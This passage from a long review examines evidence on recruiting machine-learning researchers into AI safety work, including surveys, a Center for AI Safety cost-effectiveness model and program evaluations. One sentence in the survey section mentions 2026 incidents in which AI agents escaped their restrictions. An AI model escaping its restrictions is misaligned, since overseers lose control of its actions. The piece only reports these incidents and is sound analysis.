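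Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation, and said there was no data on what researchers thought after reading each kind. Another participant defended the gentle approach, arguing that an uncontroversial text might start researchers thinking about the subject, and that a few months or a year later they might be more open to the arguments about extinction or even arrive at them on their own. Recruitment through robustness was based on the same hope. A third participant was alarmed by the suggestion and wanted arguments chosen because they were true, not because they were convincing.

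Gates recorded how the 28 seemed to feel about alignment after the whole survey. Two appeared highly interested, six fairly interested, and two "actively aggravated". In the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates wrote that this ratio was "not great" and that the numbers should be better before the project grew. It is hard to tell how much the survey contributed to the eight researchers' interest, since some may have been interested beforehand. Because everyone read all the texts, their interest can't be attributed to any single one.

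### A hundred conversations in academia

Marius Hobbhahn took a more informal approach while he was a doctoral student in Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students. These included short chats, talks and discussions of a poster he presented at two gatherings of young European researchers. He kept no systematic record, so his account is based on impressions.

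Hobbhahn found academics more open to the subject than he had expected. They were less likely to take him seriously if he began with existential risk, and more likely to be interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see inside a neural network or to control a powerful one. He advised raising existential risk later in the conversation, but he didn't conceal it. When a commenter noticed that his poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than humans, he replied that many conversations did reach existential risk, usually after about half an hour.

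Hobbhahn reported that the core arguments usually worked well when he explained them in as much detail as Cotra does, but participants in Gates and Burns's readings test ranked Cotra's essay second from last. This may be because the argument is easier to accept from a fellow doctoral student who can answer questions than from a stranger's essay, though nobody appears to have tested this. Hobbhahn also found professors and postdocs the most dismissive, whereas Gates found that researchers with a higher h-index were more accepting. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, and he suspected that they were less inclined to defer to a student.

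Many people asked Hobbhahn how they could contribute. He wanted them to change their research, but they were often more interested in relabelling their existing topic as AI safety than in changing it substantially. Hobbhahn admitted that he had done this himself. He thought it understandable, because a student who moves into an unfamiliar field risks publishing less and being taken less seriously.

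He wrote, without giving a figure, that even academics who agreed the problem was very large and knew how they could help "rarely change their actions". He knew of people who had entered AI safety because of talking to him, but did not say how many. He had stopped trying to convince people. Instead, he explained why some researchers work on AI safety, suggested a few routes into it close to the listener's own work, and hoped for the best.

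In a later comment reviewing the post, Hobbhahn guessed that "probably still less than 1 in 10" people meaningfully changed what they did. By then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. He found these groups much more receptive than he had expected, and some had begun to spread the message. Because he was talking to few academics, the guess is poor evidence about machine-learning researchers, although it is consistent with what he had said about them earlier.

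One commenter worried that avoiding the topic of existential risk would leave people thinking that AI safety is about self-driving cars or fairness, a confusion Hobbhahn had often encountered. Hobbhahn replied that he advised only against starting with existential risk. The worry applies more strongly to a workshop on robustness, where there may be no later discussion in which to raise the topic.

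### Comparing the arguments directly

The natural way to test the safety-adjacent framing against the candid one is to give similar researchers one or the other and compare the results. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came close to doing this. ("P(doom)" is insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field e-mailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Of these, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that supported the study.

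Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage that took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again. Survey software assigned each of them at random to one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell's summary of the worry that machines may pursue the wrong objectives
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies, mostly ones other than AI
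- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *Wired* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which did not mention existential risk

Field included the *Wired* article as a baseline. But the article is about preventing misuse and doesn't mention extinction, so it also closely resembles what a researcher hears from an organizer who uses a safety-adjacent framing. The other three passages are more candid, and of these Joy's is the least directly about AI.

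After reading the passages, participants were slightly less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more inclined to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The changes were too small and uncertain for Field to conclude that the passages had any effect. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. The four groups responded similarly, which Field took as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text does not change.

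The survey was probably too small to detect a modest effect from a five-minute reading. Only 87 people got past the reading into the last part, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. With groups of that size, a comparison of final answers would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more, the distance between "neutral" and "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but Field still had little chance of detecting a modest effect. Some opinions also had limited room to move, as 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned.

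Field offers a hopeful explanation for skepticism, which is that many experts don't know the ideas of AI safety. On his measure, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's story of the memo, and people who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried read more about the subject, and the safety fellows in the sample were both worried and well read. If ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect Russell's passage to have changed readers' views somewhat more, though it was only a few pages long.

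Field also measured opinions a few minutes after the reading, but recruiters need to know who would accept each kind of invitation, who would come back, and what they would work on a year later. For example, a safety-adjacent invitation might bring in 100 researchers, two of whom eventually prioritize catastrophic risk, while a candid one might bring in 20, four of whom do. Field's participants agreed to take the survey before they saw a passage, so he could not observe this trade-off.

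Two newer studies tested explicit warnings on other audiences. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained aware of its present harms. This answers a common complaint that explicit warnings distract the public from those harms, but it doesn't address whether such warnings put researchers off.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, presented him with counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent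 disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from about 51% to 57%.

The rise in estimates depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments. Of the 15 who knew a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described their knowledge as expert level, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but they consider the evidence weak, and only two experts lowered their estimates.

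The audience had chosen to hear about extinction, and most of it came from outside academia. Their initial estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree. "Expert" meant someone familiar with the arguments about AI risk, so the ten experts may have included few or no machine-learning researchers.

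## Surveys of people in catastrophic-risk work and of the wider profession

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had influenced their careers. Asya Bergal published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues that more people should go into capacity building, the funder's term for field-building. She works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this work.

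### Who answered the career surveys

Each survey drew a few hundred people. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Bergal's team found them ad hoc, partly through the field-building organizations. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, described the 2020 respondents as "a subset of people doing (or interested in) longtermist priority work", which roughly means work the funder thought most important for the long-term future. The basic question in 2020 was what had mattered on a person's path toward such work, which assumed that respondents had moved toward it.

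In 2023, 329 respondents listed, without preset options, the four influences they considered most important to their current careers. Answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity", and 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. The table shows the leading answers, followed by some others that bear on recruitment. Bergal warns that the grouping of answers was somewhat subjective.

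| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's machine-learning boot camps | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS, the early form of the MATS fellowship | 6 | 2% |
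| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

MATS, AGI Safety Fundamentals and Redwood are the clearest cases of technical training or coursework on the published list. At most 18 people, about 5% of the total, named any of them. None is safety-adjacent, since MATS and AGI Safety Fundamentals present AI risk as their subject and Redwood is a safety research organization. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are also among the most candid writers on AI risk.

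The list includes no grant or course in robustness, or in any other topic chosen for its respectability. Some of the 14 people who named Open Philanthropy may have meant a research grant, but they could equally have meant its staff or its published research. The list also covers only common answers, the rarest of which had five mentions, so a robustness workshop named by two or three people would probably not appear.

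### Why 60% is not a conversion rate

A program's conversion rate is the share of the people it reached who moved into catastrophic-risk work because of it. The survey alone can't measure this rate, because it includes only some of the people who moved and none of those who were reached but did something else.

Suppose five people name the same robustness course among their top influences. If the course had ten students, at least half of them ended up in or near this work. If it had 500, only 1% are known to have done so, and the rest may have returned to other machine learning research or left the field. The survey results would be the same in both cases. University groups have the same problem, because 82 people named them but we don't know how many students came to a few meetings and left.

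Researchers who entered through robustness and stayed there are especially easy to miss. For example, a professor might accept a robustness grant in 2020, gradually come to see extinction as the main reason for her work, and still publish on adversarial attacks. She would count as a success for the safety-adjacent approach but might not be on a field-building organization's mailing list. The survey would also have excluded a professor who took the same grant and never thought further about extinction, because he would not have qualified.

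The absence of robustness grants from the list is weak evidence that the approach failed. If all twelve of Open Philanthropy's robustness grantees had changed their priorities, answered the survey and credited their grants, they would have made up less than 4% of respondents. University groups reach far more people, so they would top a list like this even if each member were much less likely to be persuaded.

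Bergal cautions that because the funder ran the survey, respondents may have been thinking of programs it funds. Her team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data. She also notes that the results mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. She thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly.

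Other people who cite the figure tend to leave out these warnings. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites "over 60%" to support its view that the field would have grown much less without active field-building, though it credits some of the growth to interest in language models. It describes the respondents as people in the field, but some were only likely to enter it. 80,000 Hours has an interest in the result because it is the second most common influence on the list.

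### What Bergal claims for the data

Bergal argues that "intentional efforts make a big difference to individual career trajectories", and that some easy interventions do this reliably. She is responding to the view that people choose careers too chaotically for anyone to steer them. Besides the survey, she offers personal accounts, which she says she partly cherry-picked.

Some of these accounts are quite convincing about what the person would otherwise have done. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird". A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to gather information instead of waiting until he was certain, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then spent a year on safety internships. He could have had a career in finance, so it is believable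 that the call and the internships made a difference.

But he had also found LessWrong as a teenager, years before he did any machine-learning research. Someone gave Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, then founded the safety organization Apollo Research. Both encountered the arguments about catastrophic AI risk before taking up machine-learning research, whereas recruitment through robustness relies on the opposite order.

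The data support a modest version of Bergal's claim. Many people in or near catastrophic-risk work credit particular groups, advisers and events, often in enough detail to be plausible, and they are unlikely to all be mistaken. "Reliably" is harder to defend without knowing how many people got the same advice or went to the same events and carried on as before. The surveys don't support extending the claim to established machine-learning researchers who were invited to work on something else.

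Not every career change is a gain for safety, either. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggested that, loosely speaking, efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk had produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might have done more harm than good if those companies are counted among the results. The reply was that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't settle this dispute, which is about how to count the people who were persuaded.

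### Growing support for safety research

Support for prioritizing AI safety research also grew in the wider profession. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. The share who said society should prioritize AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* gives 70% for 2023.

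This is a large background trend. A program that recruited 100 robustness researchers in 2016 could have reported 20 new supporters of more safety research by 2022 without having had any effect on them. If their views had matched the profession's, the number of supporters would have risen from 49 to 69.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, 17% of those contacted. Of these researchers, 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. The paper gives the 2016 figure as 47%, slightly lower than the one AI Impacts reported. If these surveys are comparable, support rose by about 20 points in three years and then hardly changed, even after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

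The survey results may not be comparable, because Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of AI safety to making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". An organizer using a safety-adjacent framing would describe it similarly, and a researcher could want more of all three without having any view on extinction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may explain some of the increase.

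The surveys also measure support relative to the amount of safety research at the time, which grew between 2016 and 2023. A researcher who answered "more" in 2023 was asking for a higher level than one who gave the same answer in 2016, when the field was very small. The amount of safety research people wanted could therefore have kept rising from 2019 to 2023, even though measured support stayed flat.

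Average support can rise between AI Impacts surveys without anyone being persuaded, because each survey reaches a largely different group of people. If a profession had 1,000 members in 2016, 49% of them supporters, and gained 2,000 newcomers by 2022, 79% of them supporters, support across all 3,000 would be 69% even if none of the original members had changed their views. Newcomers do seem more supportive. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which reworked the 2022 data, found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. Researchers who had thought a lot about human-level AI were also more sympathetic, but it is unclear whether thinking about it persuaded them or they thought about it because they were already worried.

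### Estimates of catastrophe moved at a different time

AI Impacts also asks about outcomes as bad as human extinction and about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of existing | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
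|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 question was about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. Later surveys kept that question and added others directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions drew similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

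Support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, while the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not change. A growing expectation of extinction therefore doesn't seem to explain the rise, but other concerns easily could. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate 13 problems that companies and governments should manage, and the top five were bias in criminal justice, unsafe autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, loss of privacy and mass surveillance. Researchers rated the alignment of AI with human values as less important than the American public did.

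Researchers' concern also grew less than the later doubling of the median suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small number of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, the figure was 51% for three versions combined, so the share rose by at most about 13 percentage points, which is far from doubling.

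Forecasts of AI timelines also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers asked in 2024 when every occupation could be automated gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than the date in the table. Comparing participants with the profession would require asking both groups exactly the same questions.

### Who replies to the surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, about a fifth. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This makes it less likely that differences between those groups skewed the results, but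 within any group, researchers worried about AI may still have been more likely to reply. A reader of the 2022 results noticed that the survey displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and AI Impacts said it knew of no good way to find out whether this had affected who took part.

The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because they draw names from conferences where those companies publish less and less. A grantee who moved to such a company, as Madry did, would be hard to compare with the researchers surveyed.

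The latest round also predates the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll can't extend AI Impacts' series because its sample is small and its questions are new, so it remains uncertain how far opinion has moved since 2024.

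### Supporting safety research and choosing to do it

AI Impacts asks what society should do, and answering doesn't commit respondents to doing anything themselves. A computer-vision researcher can want governments to spend ten times as much on safety and still intend to stay in computer vision for the rest of her career, perhaps because she thinks other people are better suited to safety work or that her own work is just as valuable. Respondents who want only a small increase from a very low level also count among the 70%.

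In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety prioritized more, but only 15% said they were "very familiar" with it, the answer meant for people who had worked on the topic. Even that 15% is generous as a measure of concern about catastrophe, because under the survey's definition anyone who had worked on robustness could choose that answer.

Gates's interviews showed a similar gap, with many researchers accepting the argument about alignment but few interested in working on it. The gap is likely also present in Field's 2025 survey, where more than three quarters of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A survey could measure priorities better by asking researchers which project they would drop to make room for safety work, or what they would do with a year of unrestricted funding, and then checking a year or two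 later what they had done.

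## A model that estimates how far researchers shift

A funder choosing between a workshop and a prize needs to know how many researchers each would move, which surveys of the profession can't show. In July 2023, an analysis commissioned by the Center for AI Safety put numbers on this for programs in its own portfolio. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three events for people already working in machine learning:

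- the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition about trojans, which is another name for backdoors hidden in a model
- an ML safety social at the NeurIPS conference
- an ML safety workshop at NeurIPS, which took paper submissions and gave out prizes

The analysis expresses the value of all three in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist who stays in AI, has average ability for the profession, and is at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. A year on a topic that the Center considers ten times as relevant counts as ten, and a year on a topic with limited relevance to safety counts as zero.

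For one participant, the expected number of these years is

Q = s × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt, where t runs from 0 to 60 years.

At each moment t, h is the amount of research the person does, r the relevance of the topic, p the person's productivity compared with their peak, d a discount for work done later, and q the chance that the person is still in AI. The integral adds up the product of these over a 60-year career. The model multiplies the result by s, the value of this type of researcher compared with a research scientist, and by a, the person's ability. A program's benefit is the total for all participants with the program minus the total without it, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

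In a simple example from the Center for AI Safety, a program spends $100,000 on 100 researchers who would otherwise each spend 60 years on topics with a relevance of zero. With the program, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead, and every other factor equals 1. The program therefore gains 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 quality-adjusted years per researcher, or 60 in total. Dividing by the cost of $0.1 million gives 600 per $1 million. The result would be the same if one researcher switched to robustness for her whole career and the other 99 didn't switch at all.

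The example leaves out the discount on future research. The Center counts research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, so a 60-year career is worth about 4.5 years of present work. That discount alone lowers the example's result from 600 to about 45 per $1 million.

### Where the shift enters

In the model, a program's lasting effect comes through r(t), the relevance of participants' work after the program ends. This term measures changes in topic but not in priorities, so a researcher who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone but keeps studying the same topic adds nothing to the program's estimated benefit.

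The relevance scale still gives field-builders a reason to care about the few people who go further. The Center puts adversarial robustness at 1, trojans at 10 and power aversion, which is research on keeping AI systems from seeking power, at 100. Suppose a program brings 100 people into robustness from topics worth zero. If all of them stay, they produce 100 units a year. If one moves on to power aversion, the total rises to 199, and that person accounts for about half of it. Some safety researchers rank the topics differently and would get another answer.

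For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the Center for AI Safety believed that scientists, professors and doctoral students had a 50% chance of already working on trojans research before they entered. Otherwise, it assumed they worked on less relevant topics. It valued trojans research at 10 times as much as robustness research, and the other topics at a tenth as much. With robustness set to 1, average relevance before the challenge was 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

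The Center then assumed that 2% of their research moved to trojans, which it says raised the average to 5.15. This fits only if the 2% applies to the half that was not already on trojans. One percent of all the research then moves from 0.1 to 10, and the average becomes 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 5.149. If the move had been 2% of all research, the average would have been about 5.25. Other rates can go through the same sum:

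| Share of the off-topic half that moves | Research on trojans afterwards | Average relevance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.05 | 0 |
| 2% | 51% | 5.149 | 0.099 |
| 10% | 55% | 5.545 | 0.495 |

At 0%, the challenge has no lasting effect, and its only benefit is the trojans research people did to enter it. At 10%, the lasting gain is five times the gain the model assumes. The benefit of the entries stays the same, so the estimate for the whole challenge would rise from 26 quality-adjusted years to at most about 130, or from 390 to about 2,000 per $1 million.

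### The estimates

The table gives the main results, with three rows at the end for comparison. Two are hypothetical grants for work on trojans, one paying a very able scientist for one year and the other a very able doctoral student for five. The third is ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer course, from the companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

| Program | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
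|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
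| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

In the model, a social that cost $5,200 is 74 times as cost-effective as the Trojan Detection Challenge, mostly because it cost less per participant and drew more senior people. The social cost about $15 per participant and the challenge about $300, a factor of 20. The social also drew many professors, while the challenge drew many engineers, and the Center values a professor at 10 scientists and an engineer at a tenth of a scientist. In a reply to a comment, defenders of the analysis estimated that average seniority was about seven times higher at the social, and that the assumed shift in participants' direction was about half as large. Together these factors give 20 × 7 ÷ 2 = 70, which is close to the published ratio.

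The social's score is a rate, and nobody could spend $1 million on socials. That would pay for about 190 of them, and there aren't enough large conferences to host them or enough new people to invite. The Center for AI Safety says that socials scale much less well than prizes or workshops, and that it does not conclude that prizes and workshops aren't worth running.

The hypothetical prize on power aversion is the same as the Trojan Detection Challenge except that it has $15,000 less in awards and a topic relevance of 100 instead of 10. The Center says that a topic ten times as relevant brings ten times the benefit, but its estimates for the two prizes differ by a factor of 19 (490 against 26). This is probably because half the entrants to the trojans challenge were already working on trojans and had nowhere to shift. If hardly anyone was already working on power aversion, a 2% shift would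 affect the full 2% of research, with a gain of about 100 each time, or 2.0 on average. That is 20 times the 0.099 for the real challenge. The formula therefore accounts for selection by assigning much less benefit to a prize that attracts people who already work on its subject.

ML Safety Scholars scored lowest, although most of its graduates had come to see AI safety as more important. The Center assumed that the course changed the relevance of their later research only slightly. Undergraduates also take years to become researchers. At a 20% annual discount, work done in eight years, about when a third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate, counts for only a sixth as much as work done now. Adjusting for productivity, for leaving the field and for time reduced the course's score from 1,000 to 19 per $1 million. The Center published this low score for its own program, and had by then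 discontinued the course.

### What the results depend on

The discount lowers every professional program's score by roughly the same factor. With the allowances for productivity and for leaving AI, it cuts the scores of the challenge, the social and the workshop by a factor of about 14 each, so their order stays the same. The discount matters much more when comparing professionals with students. The Center argues for a 20% discount on the grounds that young subfields often grow exponentially, so a topic that starts a year earlier might have 20% more researchers. It also thinks 30% is plausible. It acknowledges that others expect the best safety research to need more advanced models. Someone who agreed with them would rate student programs more highly.

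The relevance weights can change the results far more. The Center for AI Safety points out that moving a researcher for certain from a topic worth 0 to one worth 10 has the same value as a 1% chance of moving them to one worth 1,000. Reasonable people could disagree about the weights so much that their estimates of a program's impact differ by more than a factor of 1,000.

The Center also varied less contentious inputs, such as the number of senior participants and the gap in value between scientists and everyone else. The estimates for the challenge and the workshop were fairly stable on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling looks small. The estimate for the social was not, because fixed costs took up half of its tiny budget. In one test, staff hours rose by about 80% and wages by a third, which could leave no money for guests.

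The comparison with direct funding depends on how long each program's effects are assumed to last. The Center assumed that a social slightly changes its guests' research for the rest of their careers, but that a doctoral student paid to study trojans for five years drops the subject when the money ends. If anything, the opposite seems more likely to me. If the student kept studying trojans after graduating, the same formula would give roughly 100 more quality-adjusted years, before allowing for reduced productivity or for leaving AI. The estimate for the grant would then rise from 35 to about 430 per $1 million, slightly more than for the Trojan Detection Challenge.

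### Nobody measured the shift

To get figures such as the 2% for the Trojan Detection Challenge, the Center asked practitioners with experience of each program what they believed participants worked on before and after it, rather than examining papers. It then adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another. It calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and says that people supplied most of them after "a short moment of thought". The estimates of benefit can't be evidence that researchers shift, because a shift is one of their inputs.

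The guesses for the workshop are at least tied to awards the organizers gave to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers' appendices. The Center for AI Safety thought it plausible that the awards, along with the usual effects of a workshop, slightly changed what these researchers worked on later, but it does not report checking their later papers for such a change.

The guess about the social's effect drew the most specific criticism. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum went through the code and found that attendees' average relevance rose about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.2574, which he thought was surprising for a single social. A line in the code seemed to give about 103 people an increase of 0.2 each, and he asked where that number came from. The total increase was also divided among 400 attendees, although simulated attendance averaged about 312. In its own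 rough count, the Center treated anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee.

His figures roughly reproduce the published result of 150. The simulated guests counted as about 680 scientists because so many were senior. Multiplying 680 by the gain of 0.0514 and by the 4.5 years that a discounted career is worth gives about 157. The whole benefit of the social depends on that gain of 0.0514. With a tenth of that gain, the social would score about 2,900 per $1 million and still beat the Trojan Detection Challenge, but it would score zero if the guests went back to what they were doing before.

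On LessWrong, another reader asked how the Center had estimated the number of "conversions". The reply described the practitioners' guesses, conceded that the process was far from perfect, and said that a future version should survey participants before and after. It added that the programs' relative scores did not depend very heavily on conversions. The reader answered that changing every program's conversion rate by the same amount would leave the order alone, but that the order would presumably change if workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials. He is right. The order is stable only if the shifts differ by a factor of about two, as the practitioners guessed, and their guesses are the only evidence for that.

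Readers of the student analysis also had trouble finding where its inputs came from. One asked which inputs reflected the Center's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. Another looked in the published code but could not find the assumption that the scientist and doctoral student in the comparison grants were ten times as able as the average researcher. The replies did explain how the comparison figures were calculated. The scientist's score, for instance, starts at 100 (ten times the relevance multiplied by ten times the ability) and falls to 84 after small reductions for time and productivity.

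The Center for AI Safety itself said that asking practitioners is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter." It recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control population. It also suggested ways to hold participants accountable for what they work on afterwards.

### Later uses

Half a year later, Holton and Yagudin (2024) did look at research records, for a different program. Their *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* traced 101 participants from three camps, which put people interested in AI safety into small teams that work with a mentor for a few weeks. Not counting camp projects, 21 participants published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Eight of those 21, or 7.9% of all the participants traced, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly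 changed direction because of the camp.

That is about four times the 2% assumed for the Trojan Detection Challenge, but the 7.9% counts people who started publishing, whereas the 2% is a share of experienced researchers' work. The camp's participants were also already interested in AI safety and spent weeks on the program. The evaluation had no comparison group. In a survey of alumni, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, which would be 1.6% of all 249 participants if nobody else did. Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5% to 10%. The camp's organizers commissioned the evaluation, and the directors of the research firm, including Yagudin, were alumni of the camp.

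A forum discussion of the camp also used the Center's unit. One person assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and did ten quality-adjusted years of work, which gives 333 such years per $1 million. Another replied that nobody can do ten such years at a 20% discount rate, and that many of the camp's alumni would be engineers, who count for a tenth as much. Assuming about 4.5 years each and counting only half the new researchers lowered the estimate to about 75, and a three-year delay before they started work would halve that. Using the unit was helpful because the two people had to state what they disagreed about, but neither had measured how relevant the alumni's research was.

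An April 2024 post in which the Centre for Effective Altruism sought a co-founder for a spin-off to support AI safety groups also links to the student analysis, but the link doesn't show that anyone relied on the numbers. One forum reader asked whether the Center for AI Safety had changed its programs because of the results or still used the approach, and apparently got no answer. The Center does not seem to have published a revised version that replaces the guesses with measured shifts.

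## Why the shift is hard to attribute, and studies that could detect it

The Center for AI Safety had to guess how much its events influenced researchers because nobody had followed up with them afterward. Complete follow-up would help a great deal, but an evaluator would still be unsure what a program had caused. Suppose a funder runs a workshop on robustness for 200 machine-learning researchers and learns three years later what all of them work on. Sixty (30%) work on catastrophic risk, and 50 (25%) would have done so without the workshop, so the workshop accounts for ten people, or 5% of those who came.

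### One workshop, several estimates

The funder can observe the 30% but not the 25%. Suppose 20 of the 50 had already decided to work on catastrophic risk when they applied, and the other 30 decided to during the three years, as some of their colleagues elsewhere did. The effect the funder reports then depends on the comparison it makes.

| Method | Calculation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who now works on catastrophic risk | 60 of 200 | 30 points |
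| Subtract those who had decided before applying | 30% − 10% | 20 points |
| Compare with robustness researchers who never applied, 12% of whom now do such work | 30% − 12% | 18 points |
| Ask the 60 whether the workshop made the difference (30 say yes) | 30 of 200 | 15 points |
| Compare with what the same 200 people would have done | 30% − 25% | 5 points |

Excluding participants who had already decided to work on catastrophic risk before the workshop removes the most obvious selection effect, but any change they shared with the rest of the profession would still be attributed to the workshop. Surveys of conference authors show that this background trend is large. Comparing participants with robustness researchers who never applied helps account for the trend, since both groups lived through the same three years. But applicants are often already curious about the subject, which makes them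 more likely to end up working on it with or without a workshop.

Asking participants whether the workshop changed their priorities overstates its effect, because 20 of the people who would have shifted anyway credit it. Some hope for another grant, and others misremember what first persuaded them. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's courses, described the difficulty in 2024: "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

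The figures from MATS are open to much the same question. In an alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, objects that this combines two quite different answers. She also points out that 46% of alumni responded and that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this keen are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research by themselves. She is probably right about many of them, though someone willing to take part unpaid may still need a mentor.

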